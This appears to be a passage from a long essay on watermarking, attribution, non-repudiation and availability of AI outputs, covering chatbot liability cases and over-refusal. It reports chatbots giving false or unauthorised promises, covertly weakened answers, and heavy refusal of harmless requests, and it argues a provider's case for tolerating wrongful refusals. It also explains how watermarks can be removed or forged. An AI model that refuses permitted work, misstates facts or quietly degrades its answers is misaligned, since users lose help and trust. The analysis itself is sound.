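$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Ver}(s) \neq R(s)\big] \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

Ver(*s*) is the detector's verdict on *s*. A false positive is a text with Ver(*s*) = 1 and *R*(*s*) = 0, and a false negative is a text with Ver(*s*) = 0 and *R*(*s*) = 1. These definitions make both errors precise, whereas earlier papers described each watermark's guarantees in terms specific to that watermark.

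The selection rule is necessary because models can reproduce existing text. If a user asks a model to repeat a page of *The Hobbit*, that page enters the ledger, and a provider that claimed everything in the ledger could claim Tolkien's words. Song and Shahabi therefore require that no text fixed in advance can become attributable, whatever prompts a user tries. In practice, the rule has to exclude any response the model was very likely to give.

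This requirement protects providers and authors from false claims of ownership, but it also prevents customers with complaints from attributing to the provider many of the short, plain answers that people act on. For example, anyone could write down "Yes, your policy covers burst pipes" before the assistant generates it, so no acceptable rule can attribute that sentence to the provider, even if the ledger shows that the assistant gave exactly that reply.

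Another difficulty is that the ledger grows while the detector's key stays the same. Someone who watches a response appear could guess its last bit and submit the completed text before the model generates that bit. The correct answer at that moment would be no, but half the time the guess would be right, and the correct answer would change to yes once the model generated the bit. A detector with a fixed key can't adjust to that change. The remedy is to allow questions only at the ends of blocks, so that someone would have to guess a whole block correctly.

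Song and Shahabi show that a known scheme is faithful for a model that outputs only fair coin flips, which would be gibberish. For ordinary language models, the scheme's guarantee about false negatives still holds, but its guarantee about false positives does not. They suggest a looser standard with two ideal functions, one strict and one generous. The detector must accept whatever the strict function accepts and reject whatever the generous one rejects, and it may do either for anything in between. They also conjectured that robust signatures could be built, and two months later they built them with Lin.

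The ledger is a good candidate for the reference object that generated text otherwise lacks. It is created with the output and doesn't depend on the output being true. It shows what the model generated, just as the insurer's file shows what its letter said, but it can't show whether the policy covers the pipe.

But providers have reasons not to keep such a record. It would contain private conversations and create legal liability, and some business services promise to retain nothing. If the public could check texts against the ledger, the provider would also have to update it constantly and share all of it. For these reasons, Song and Shahabi treat the ledger as an ideal and replace it with a short key that the provider fixes before the first conversation. Nobody has to store the conversations, and the proof guarantees that the detector gives the same results as the ledger would.

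That guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. If the insurer and the customer disagree about a reply and nobody kept the record, neither can check whether the detector was right. A signed attestation like Guan's avoids this problem by giving the customer a record to keep, but it fails after the smallest edit. A third option is recoverability, in which the text itself carries enough information to restore most of the original.

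### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

These schemes promise to survive small changes. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, ask for much more. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse, and weak if it survives only a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

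- The attacker can judge whether a text is a good response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes lead efficiently to a typical good response, wherever the attacker started.

The proof starts from the fact that a detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of the good responses to a prompt, say 1%. If an attacker keeps making small changes to the text and discards any that lower its quality, the text eventually becomes a roughly random pick from the good responses, and the detector has about a 1% chance of flagging it. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the watermark's design, or to have a model as powerful as the one that wrote the text.

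The attacker also doesn't have to preserve the meaning. A student who wants an unmarked essay needs one that would get the same grade, and that essay may make quite different points. The theorem therefore has less force when the content has to stay the same. A customer who wanted to remove the mark but keep the exact claim about coverage would have far fewer texts to choose from.

Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, because checking an answer is usually easier than producing it. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) questions the second assumption. The original argument works only if small changes can lead from any good response to any other without passing through bad ones, and if the sequence of texts doesn't fall into a cycle. Good responses might instead form separate groups, with only bad responses between them. Even if the assumption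 holds, an attacker without access to the detector can't easily tell when to stop. These objections imply that removing a watermark is slower and less certain in practice, but they don't show that any watermark is strong.

*Disappearing Ink* (2025) disputes the first assumption for program code. A perfect judge would have to decide whether a program does exactly what the prompt asked, and computability theory shows that no method can do this for every program. That is correct, but an attacker only needs a judgement that is good enough for the program at hand, and programmers make such judgements every day by running tests.

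The impossibility theorem doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, whose watermark is weak in this sense. Their watermark is guaranteed to survive only a limited share of substitutions, while the attacker in the theorem ends up with a text that may have little in common with the original. If that text is far from the model's outputs, unforgeability requires the detector to reject it, because otherwise the provider would be blamed for text its model never generated.

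Researchers have both erased and forged the watermarks of existing schemes, and *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) lists removal and spoofing among the threats that anyone claiming robustness has to address. Weak watermarks still have uses, such as keeping a model's own text out of its training data and making large-scale deception harder, but they won't stop a determined attacker.

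### What counts as a false attribution

False alarms are usually defined only for text written independently of the watermark's key. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) explains that a detector calculates how surprising a text's score would be if its author had written it that way. This assumption fits someone who has never seen the model's output, but not a customer who has argued with the assistant for a week and then writes a complaint that borrows some of its phrases. Lin and colleagues add that even people who never use a model may come to write more like one as its phrases spread.

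False alarms also become more likely when nobody knows which company's model to suspect. Phan and colleagues warn that a text is more likely to match some pattern by chance as the number of accepted keys grows. If a newspaper checked a human-written letter with 20 companies' detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false match would be about 18%, assuming independent errors. The tolerable error rate depends on the use, because flagging a text for a second look requires much less evidence than making an accusation in court.

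All of this assumes that everyone agrees on which attributions are false. People may disagree about edited, translated or mixed text even when they know exactly how it was produced.

| What happened | Wording compared with the model's output | Who answers for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The customer changes "not" to "now" | One word differs | The customer |
| The customer corrects a misspelt street name | One word differs | Still the insurer |
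| A friend translates the reply into Polish by hand | Almost every word differs | The insurer, and the friend for the translation |
| The customer pastes one paragraph of the reply into a letter | One paragraph is identical | The insurer for that paragraph, the customer for the rest |
| The assistant copies out the customer's own statement | Nothing differs | The customer |

A rule that counts changed words can't separate the first two rows, because any limit strict enough to reject the reversal would also reject the harmless correction. The rule also gets the third row wrong, because the translated reply makes the insurer's claim in words very different from anything the model generated.

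Measuring distance in meaning would handle those three rows better, but it would also attribute to the provider text that other people wrote independently. A neighbour who had never read the assistant's reply might also write that home policies usually cover burst pipes. A rule based on meaning would attribute that sentence to the provider, along with much of what insurers print in their own leaflets.

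No distance measure gets the last row right. The two texts are identical, so their distance is zero, but the customer wrote the statement and the model only repeated it. Comparing the texts can't show who wrote them. A rule has to consider how the text was produced, as Song and Shahabi's selection rule does by taking the prompt into account.

Lin and colleagues reach a similar view from the technical side. They doubt that any single closeness rule can capture the variety of attribution decisions people make, which is partly why they offer recovery. A teacher who can see the generated passage next to the student's version can judge whether the student used the model in a permitted way. An ombudsman who sees "not" in the recovered reply and "now" in the customer's copy can tell what happened without a threshold. The detector would recover nothing from the Polish translation, so the customer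 would need to have kept the original.

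## Can a provider, deployer or user deny an output?

Suppose the customer with the burst pipe did keep the assistant's original reply and shows it to an ombudsman. The insurer could deny that its assistant produced the reply. It could admit that but deny responsibility because a machine wrote it, or accept responsibility but deny having promised to pay. Non-repudiation, in the security sense, addresses the first denial by supplying evidence that the assistant produced the reply. The other two raise legal questions that a signature can't settle.

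### Who could sign

This kind of evidence has to identify an "evidence subject", as ISO calls it. Here, that could be the model, the provider, the insurer or the customer.

The model is the weakest candidate for signing an output. A model that a company serves has no signing key of its own. Its operator could connect it to a signing program, but whoever runs the server could use that program without the model, so the signature would be evidence about the operator. Hiding a key in the weights wouldn't help either, because anyone who obtained a copy of the weights could extract the key and sign.

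Even with a key, sampled text would not be a commitment. A person who signs a contract has settled on its terms and expects to be held to them. If a model gives "covered" a probability of 90% and "not covered" 10% (invented figures), about one in ten customers who ask the same question will be told "not covered". A person who gave both answers would have contradicted themselves, and we could ask which one they meant. But both of the model's answers are legitimate samples from one distribution, so the reply one customer received is poor evidence of any settled position.

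The provider, the insurer and the customer can all hold keys.

| Party | What it could sign | What the signature would show | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The request together with the reply, as in Guan's AEX protocol | Its servers returned this reply to this request | Whether the policy covers the pipe |
| Insurer | The reply as its website displayed it | The insurer's website gave the customer this text | Whether the insurer is bound by it |
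| Customer | The question | Someone with the customer's key approved these words | Whether the facts in the question are true |

The customer's signature matters because the reply depends on the question. If the customer told the assistant that the house had stood empty for six weeks, the insurer can't later complain that the customer hid this, but if the customer left it out, the insurer will want to prove that. Few customers have signing keys, so the insurer would rely on its own login records.

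The insurer's signature would be the most useful to the customer, since the insurer chose the assistant's instructions and documents. It would also protect the insurer against customers who invent replies. But it would give honest customers better evidence against the insurer, so insurers may not be eager to offer it.

### Evidence that only one side can check

The text watermarks that providers use today can only be detected with a secret key, so they are weak evidence for anyone outside the company. Suppose a provider reports that a threatening letter contains its watermark and that one of its users must have generated the letter. The provider could have generated it with its own watermarked model. It could also deny a reply that its model did generate by reporting that it found no watermark, and nobody without the key could contradict it.

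A court's expert who was given the key could confirm that the text carries the watermark, but not who put it there, and could from then on produce watermarked text too. A watermark with a public checking key would avoid this, but Lin and colleagues' version needs text far more varied than ordinary prose.

Other evidence differs mainly in who controls it:

| Evidence | Who keeps it | Who can check it | Main weakness |
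|---|---|---|---|
| Secret-key watermark | Whoever has the text | The provider and those it admits | The key holder could have made the text |
| Signed reply | The customer | Anyone with the public key | The customer has to receive and save the signed file |
| Log | The provider or the insurer | Whoever they show it to | The company can edit or delete it |
| Screenshot | The customer | Anyone can look at it, but nobody can verify it | It is easy to fake |

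A company can make its log more convincing by regularly sending a hash of it to an outsider, which would expose any later edit. That doesn't help if an entry was false when the company wrote it, and the customer still depends on the company to produce the log.

### The case for deniability

Some users don't want lasting proof of what they typed. People ask models about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and a signed transcript would be worth more to a blackmailer than an unsigned one. Several private messaging apps already address this problem by using shared keys instead of signatures, so that the recipient can't prove to anyone else who wrote a message.

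The customer with the burst pipe may want the insurer to be unable to deny its reply, but still want to be able to deny asking the question. So it makes little sense to ask for as much non-repudiation as possible, and someone has to decide who should be able to prove what to whom.

In *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe a watermark that only detectors chosen by the provider can find. The provider might choose a regulator and two research laboratories, each with its own private key. None of them can convince an outsider that the watermark is genuine.

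The model first generates a block of text. The provider signs the block with a signature that only the chosen detectors can check, and scrambles the signature so that its bits look random. The software then hides these bits in the text that follows. For each bit, it generates short passages and hashes each one to a 0 or a 1 until the result matches the bit, which takes about two attempts. A detector hashes the same passages to recover the signature, then uses its private key to check it.

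The detectors can't convince an outsider that a marked text came from the provider's model, because they could pool their keys and produce a text that looks exactly like a marked one. Even with all the detectors' keys, the outsider can't tell whether the model or the detectors produced the text. The regulator doesn't have this doubt, since it knows it didn't take part in such a forgery.

In the basic version, a forgery takes the whole group. If the regulator and the laboratories plainly never cooperate, an outsider might reasonably conclude that the text is genuine. A stronger version allows any subset of detectors to forge a text, though only members of that subset would accept it as marked. This requires a longer watermark. With *n* detectors there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and someone who held all the keys could work out which subset made a forgery by seeing which detectors accept it. The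 mark must therefore be able to distinguish 2ⁿ cases, which takes at least

$$\log_2 2^n = n \text{ bits}$$

Three detectors would need only three bits, but a million accredited journalists would need a million bits. The scheme is also fragile, because detection requires a long enough stretch of unaltered text, and translation can remove the mark.

Huang and colleagues add an optional feature, claimability, for providers that want to prove a text's origin later. The provider puts an ordinary signature into a commitment, a sealed value that it can open later but can't change, and hides the commitment in the text along with the special signature. When the provider opens the commitment, anyone can verify that its model generated the text. Nobody else can claim the text or attribute it to another provider. The intended use is copyright in valuable works such as novels.

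With claimability, the user's deniability lasts only until the provider chooses to open the commitment. The customer with the burst pipe also gets no right to have it opened. A provider could claim the outputs that earn it money and stay silent about those that cost it money. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue more generally that a company shouldn't be free to honour its chatbot's statements when it likes and disavow them when it doesn't.

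### One text, two readers

Some watermarks carry a message, such as the model's version, the time or a user ID. Claude's carries nothing about the user. Usually, anyone who can read part of the message can read all of it. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a watermark in which different people can read different layers.

In the two-layer version, the software divides the model's vocabulary into, say, 20 groups. One key and the public part of the message determine which group the next token comes from. A second key and the private part determine which token the software picks from that group. Like Aaronson's watermark, this version preserves the model's probabilities over many contexts.

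A moderator with only the first key can see which group each token belongs to and use this to recover the public part, which might be the provider's name. The choice of token within each group looks random to the moderator. In the experiments, readers with only the first key got about 50% of the private bits right, the same as guessing. An auditor with both keys could read both the public and private parts.

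The privacy reduces accuracy. With a 24-bit message in 200 tokens from the small model Llama2-7B, a reader with both keys recovered 92.5% of the bits from the two-layer version, compared with 98.1% from the best single-layer version. If errors are independent, the whole message comes out right about 15% of the time with two layers and 63% with one. Randomly replacing a tenth of the tokens lowered the two-layer version's recovery to 80% of the bits, which would leave the whole message intact about once in 200 texts. If the private part is a customer number, a single wrong bit may point to another customer. Error-correcting codes could repair some of these errors, but the message would have to be shorter.

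The layers control who learns what, but they don't make it harder to deny or forge an output. Each layer has one key for both writing and reading, so any moderator who can check the provider's name could also put that name on other text.

### A refund from Air Canada

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the best-known case about a chatbot's words, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim that involved no cryptography. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that stated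 the policy correctly.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It added that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

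Moffatt's evidence was a screenshot. Nobody seems to have questioned it, and an Air Canada employee had already admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". A deniable watermark would not have helped the airline, because a judge can accept a plausible screenshot without cryptographic proof.

The tribunal also held Air Canada's failure to produce evidence against it. The airline was best placed to show what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. An ombudsman could reason the same way about an insurer that keeps logs of its assistant's conversations but won't show them.

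Moffatt won on the basis of negligent misrepresentation, not a broken promise. The airline carelessly gave out false information, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. In such cases, the law tries to put the person where they would have been without the false information. The customer with the burst pipe could therefore recover very little, because they would have had a flooded kitchen and hired a plumber even without the assistant's reply. If the reply were a binding promise to cover the damage, the customer would be owed the whole repair bill.

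### Later rulings in Germany and China

On May 12, 2026, according to the law firm HÄRTING, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a German company that offers beauty treatments. Its chatbot had falsely told a visitor that the company's two managing directors, doctors known from television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind its answers. It also argued that nobody could establish whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the answers, and that the website texts supplied to the chatbot were correct.

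The court didn't need to know what caused the false answers. The company had put the chatbot on its site, and it showed its control over the chatbot by easily stopping the false answers after the complaint. The court treated the chatbot as the company's technical means of communication and rejected the idea that it was a third party. It left open whether a company is also responsible for errors that a user provokes with leading questions. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

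Sixteen days later, a Munich court went further in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. Google is both their provider and their deployer. In LG München I (2026), a publishing house complained that overviews had associated it with scams. The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It reasoned that if Google weren't responsible for such a claim, nobody would be, because the owners of the linked pages had never made it. It also held that Google was responsible even though users could check the links themselves.

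This case also came close to repudiation in the security sense. Google pleaded that it didn't know whether its search page had shown the disputed texts, and by then the overview had changed, so nobody could retrieve the earlier version. The court accepted a printout of a results page and emails with copies of the overviews attached. The publisher only had to make its account credible because it was seeking a temporary injunction. A full trial might require firmer evidence.

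In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) finds the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The theory may not last, since ASIS International reports that Google has announced an appeal, and the law firm SKW Schwarz contrasts the ruling with another German decision that took a different approach.

In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled that a chatbot's promise of compensation didn't bind its developer. In June 2025, a user named Liang had noticed that an AI application's answer included a university campus that didn't exist. The application's replies defended the answer and, according to City News Service, included this promise: "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". They also suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court found that an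 AI system isn't a legal person and can't make binding declarations, and that the developer hadn't authorised it to make any on the company's behalf, as Sixth Tone reports. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is now final, according to Gowling WLG.

A signed transcript would not have helped Liang, because the claim failed on the legal effect of the words. But the ruling doesn't really contradict the others. The Canadian and German decisions hold companies responsible for false information, while Liang also wanted to enforce a promise. China's courts, as Gowling WLG describes them, also ask whether the provider was at fault, whereas the Munich court could grant its injunction without finding fault. An insurer whose assistant misdescribes the insurer's policy looks much more like Air Canada than like the developer of a general chatbot that promises money to a stranger.

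Apparently no American court had decided a similar case by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). AB 316, a California statute enacted in 2025, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others share the fault.

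### Agents that buy

A user can also want to deny an output when a model acts on their behalf. Schneier and Sanders mention a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build personal agents that make purchases, and ask whether Visa will take responsibility when an agent buys something the user doesn't want.

Payment protocols for agents deal with the narrower question of what the user authorised. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, records the user's permission in signed "mandates". A user who is present for the purchase signs the exact basket and price, while one who wants the agent to buy later signs conditions in advance, such as the type of product and a price limit. The shop and the bank can then check that the purchase fits the mandate.

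Suppose the customer signs a mandate for the agent to renew the home insurance for under £400. The agent finds a policy for £380 that excludes houses left empty for over thirty days, and buys it. The purchase fits the mandate, but the customer never learned of the exclusion. If the application form included a question about whether the house is ever empty, and the agent answered no, the insurer may hold a signed form with a false answer to a question the customer never saw.

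Shirey's distinction between technical and legal non-repudiation applies here. The signature may show beyond doubt that the mandate was signed with the customer's key, but a court must still decide what the customer agreed to. Asking for a signature on every step wouldn't settle this, because people tire of such requests, and an almost automatic approval is weak evidence of understanding.

Schneier and Sanders propose that the law treat AI agents as "agents of the person or organization that deploys them". For the assistant on the insurer's website, the deployer is clearly the insurer. For a shopping agent, it could be the customer who sent it to buy a policy or the company that built and runs it. The mandate doesn't establish which, because it records the customer's instructions and not how well the agent carried them out.

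### Liability and good conduct

Non-repudiation captures one alignment goal fairly well, which is accountability after the fact. If a company can't credibly deny an output, someone can make it pay or stop. The prospect of paying may also lead the company to improve its next model, as Schneier and Sanders hope. They accept that some AI products may then become unprofitable.

Proof that the assistant made a promise doesn't ensure that the promise will be kept. When the assistant tells the customer that the insurer will pay, the claims department decides whether that happens. The model may have no record of the conversation the next day, in which case it couldn't act on the promise even if it had been trained to take promises seriously. The proof helps the customer argue for payment, but a well-behaved assistant would not have promised a payment it had no power to make.

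The evidence also doesn't establish intent, because a signed reply looks the same whether the model made an innocent mistake or had learned to reassure customers regardless of what their policies covered. The Munich court didn't have to consider fault, which is reasonable when the aim is to stop a false statement. But developers who want to fix a model need to know which kind of failure occurred.

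Later accountability also doesn't undo the harm. The tribunal's order reached Moffatt fifteen months after the flights. That delay is tolerable for a refund but much less so for bad medical advice. Liability pushes companies towards prevention, but not always towards better answers. After the complaint, Aesthetify instructed its chatbot to answer neutrally when anyone asked about specialists, and added a filter that suppresses the German word for a medical specialist. The company's website had also advertised doctors who did hold specialist titles, and the filter presumably stops the chatbot from telling patients that these doctors are specialists.

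## Is a refusal or a weaker answer a loss of availability?

If the filter on Aesthetify's chatbot keeps it from naming a real specialist, the chatbot still replies and the website stays up. The same would be true if the insurer's assistant told the customer with the burst pipe, within a second, that it couldn't discuss coverage. Whether this is a failure of availability depends on which of three promises people mean by the word:

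- The service responds. Every request gets some reply within the promised time. Status pages usually report this.
- The response is useful. The customer learns whether the policy covers the pipe.
- The service delivers the capability it advertises. The reply comes from the model and documents that the company offers, working at their normal strength.

A service can keep one of these promises and break another. A cheaper model may explain the burst-pipe clause well, which gives the customer a useful answer but not the advertised capability. Conversely, the advertised model may refuse to explain the clause.

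Under Shirey's definition, a refusal is a failure of availability only if the service's specification requires more than a reply. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define availability as maintaining service quality, but only under strains such as floods of requests and resource-intensive loops of tool use. They list over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) separately, as a risk of alignment training.

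### What a status page leaves out

Some invented figures show how far the promises can diverge. Suppose a service is up 99.9% of the time (*u*), wrongly refuses 2% of the requests it receives (*r*), and answers 5% of the rest with a weaker model that isn't good enough for the task (*d*). The share of requests that get a useful answer is

$$A = u(1-r)(1-d) = 0.999 \times 0.98 \times 0.95 \approx 0.930$$

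Out of 100,000 requests, 100 get no response, 1,998 get a wrongful refusal and about 4,895 get an inadequate answer. That leaves about 93,000 useful answers, while the status page shows 99.9% uptime. Raising uptime to 99.99% would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to *A*, but halving the wrongful refusals would add almost one percentage point.

The average also doesn't show which users are affected. An outage affects everyone and then ends, but a question that triggers a filter today will probably trigger it again tomorrow. A refusal rate of 2% could therefore mean that one customer in fifty never gets an answer.

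Ordinary monitoring can miss refusals. Web servers return a status code with every response, and 200 means success. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, when safeguards block a request on the company's API, the API returns code 200 and a stop reason, unless the developer has arranged for another model to take over. Software that counts only status codes would record that refusal as a success.

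### Failing quietly

Language models run on specialised chips that are scarce and expensive. When too many requests arrive, a system may switch to a smaller model or stop retrieving documents without visibly failing. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that an availability incident then looks like a quality incident. Engineers may spend days adjusting the model's instructions when the problem is a shortage of chips.

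Suppose the insurer's assistant normally fetches the customer's policy before answering but skips this step when it is busy. During a cold snap, many customers ask about burst pipes at once, so the assistant answers from its training data, which includes many web pages saying that home insurance usually covers burst pipes. It fluently but wrongly tells a customer that they are covered. An outage would have sent the customer to the telephone line, so the degraded service can do more harm than an outage even though it scores better on uptime.

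Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a service agreement that names a minimum model and requires working retrieval. They also recommend that the system fail visibly whenever it can't meet those terms. Under such an agreement, the wrong "yes" would count as a failure even by Shirey's definition. The insurer would still have to check whether its provider was meeting the minimum, which is as hard as detecting any undisclosed model substitution.

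### Telling the user about a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It had made the classifiers stricter than ideal, knowing they would catch some harmless requests.

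A similar scheme now covers Fable 5.2. In Claude's apps, a label shows which model answered, and users who don't want a substitute can have the conversation pause instead. Requests to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model.

The notice lets the user rephrase the question, go elsewhere or rely less on the answer, but it doesn't restore the missing capability. For biologists, the loss was large at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months. An update in August cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic doesn't recommend it for professional biology research.

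At launch, one restriction made Claude's answers less effective without notice to the user. It applied to requests about the development of frontier language models, such as the infrastructure for training them. The system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed this policy. Willison (2026) quotes the policy's rationale, which was that recent models can speed up their own development.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the covert restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. A developer whose request was affected couldn't tell a deliberately weakened answer from the best the model could do, even though a restriction this rare would hardly change any average.

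### How often models refuse harmless requests

Refusal rates depend heavily on the subject. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate text environments, including code and games, but four Claude models refused so many items that the refusals changed their scores. The last column below, calculated from the other two, counts refusals as failures.

| Model | Items refused | Score without refusals | Score with refusals as failures |
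|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 44.9% | about 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% | 36.6% | about 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 44.2% | about 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% | 36.8% | about 7% |

The two Opus models did about equally well when they answered, but Opus 5.5 succeeded on many more items overall because it refused fewer. In 99.4% of refusals, the stated reason was a restriction on cybersecurity content. Fable 5.1 refused about 71% of the items involving code, compared with about 3% of the items involving games. A company using these models for customer service would presumably see far fewer refusals.

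Trivial changes in wording can also affect whether a model refuses. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure payoff and a gamble, and had to exclude Opus 5.5 from its analysis because the model refused so often. In one task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of requests when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure payoff came first. Opus 5 refused none. The safety filter returned no reasons for the refusals, so the study couldn't establish their cause.

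Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) designed *RefusalBench* to test refusals in biology. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that involve similar work on different proteins: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and one from a toxin or a pathogen under strict legal control. In May 2026 they gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

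A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model is careful. To measure whether models distinguish between risky and harmless requests, the researchers used Youden's index:

$$J = (\text{share of high-risk prompts refused}) - (\text{share of harmless prompts refused})$$

A model that refuses everything has a *J* of 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, though six models refused more often. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all prompts. Since each version makes up a third of the prompts, it must have refused more than four-fifths of the harmless ones, which keeps its *J* below 0.2.

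The index counts refusing a high-risk prompt as correct, although those prompts also described legitimate research. A separate set of 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse gives firmer evidence of under-refusal. Eight models refused them at least 95% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts.

When a model works as an agent, one refusal can block more than one answer. Weidener and colleagues note that when a model refuses a step in an automated chain of protein-design tools, the whole chain stops.

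### The price of fewer harmful answers

A simple calculation explains why a provider might knowingly refuse harmless requests. Suppose a request is harmful with probability *p*, answering a harmful request does damage *H*, and refusing a harmless one does damage *B*. Refusal does less expected damage when

$$pH > (1-p)B, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If a harmful answer would do 999 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal, the provider should refuse whenever *p*, the probability that the request is harmful, exceeds 0.1%. Of the requests at that threshold, 999 in 1,000 are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of this kind, in which the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless. For a question about a burst pipe, the damage from a harmful answer, *H*, is small, and the same reasoning favours answering.

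The formula takes the system's ability to estimate *p* as given. If that ability doesn't improve, reducing harmful answers means more wrongful refusals. *OPIUM* (2026) measured this tradeoff on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Strengthening the internal signal associated with refusal cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that got full answers from 56.3% to 38.4%. A more selective adjustment improved on the original model in both respects, with 27.5% and 61.3%, but it reduced harmful successes much less than the first adjustment did.

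Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 responds harmlessly to harmful requests at a high rate and has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Opus 5 refused 64% of *GlobeBench* items, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result unless one separates the model from the filters around it. Anthropic's result concerns sensitive topics in its usage policy, while nearly all the *GlobeBench* refusals cited cybersecurity restrictions. In RefusalBench, 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the API's safeguards produced the refusals, rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model. A service can therefore refuse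 often even if the model it is built on rarely does.

### Running out of computing power

A service can also become unavailable because a few requests use too much computation. If a server can generate *C* tokens a second and the average answer takes *m* tokens, it can complete *C*/*m* answers a second. Suppose 95% of answers take 500 tokens and the other 5% take 10,000. The average is then 0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 975 tokens, so the server can complete only about half as many answers a second as it could if they all took 500.

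Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways a model can produce excessive output. In overthinking, the text stays relevant but continues long after it stops being useful, such as a long chain of reasoning about 2 + 3. In unbounded drift, the model starts repeating itself or looping and may not stop on its own. Agents can also start background processes that have no stopping condition.

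Attackers can provoke such behaviour, but it also happens without them. Zhang and colleagues cite the launch of DeepSeek-R1, when the service became overloaded because traffic was heavy and the model's reasoning took more computation than expected.

The extra computation may not improve the answers. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) cites evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy. Common remedies include token budgets, compressed reasoning and rules for stopping early. Darapaneni and colleagues add circuit breakers, which cut off overlong chains of tool calls. These limits protect other customers, but the customer whose request reaches the limit gets an incomplete answer or none. Sending simple questions to a smaller model also saves money, but unless the service discloses this, the customer can't distinguish it from silent degradation.

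Safety filters give attackers another way to deny service. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that an attacker can exploit a filter's false positives to block legitimate users. In current Claude models, the filters also check files and search results that the model reads, so text that a user never typed can cause a block. The refusal of an innocent question may therefore result from an ordinary error or an attack, and the user sees the same message either way.

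### Who is entitled to an answer

Classic availability protects authorised users. A bank decides beforehand who they are, and a customer who logs in may see their own account whatever their reasons. The insurer's assistant can also use a password to decide some kinds of access, such as who may ask about a particular claim.

Other requests are acceptable from one person and dangerous from another. Suppose water is coming through the ceiling and the customer asks how to open the locked door of the empty flat upstairs. A burglar could type the same words. The model has to decide from the request whether to answer this person, and it can't check their claims.

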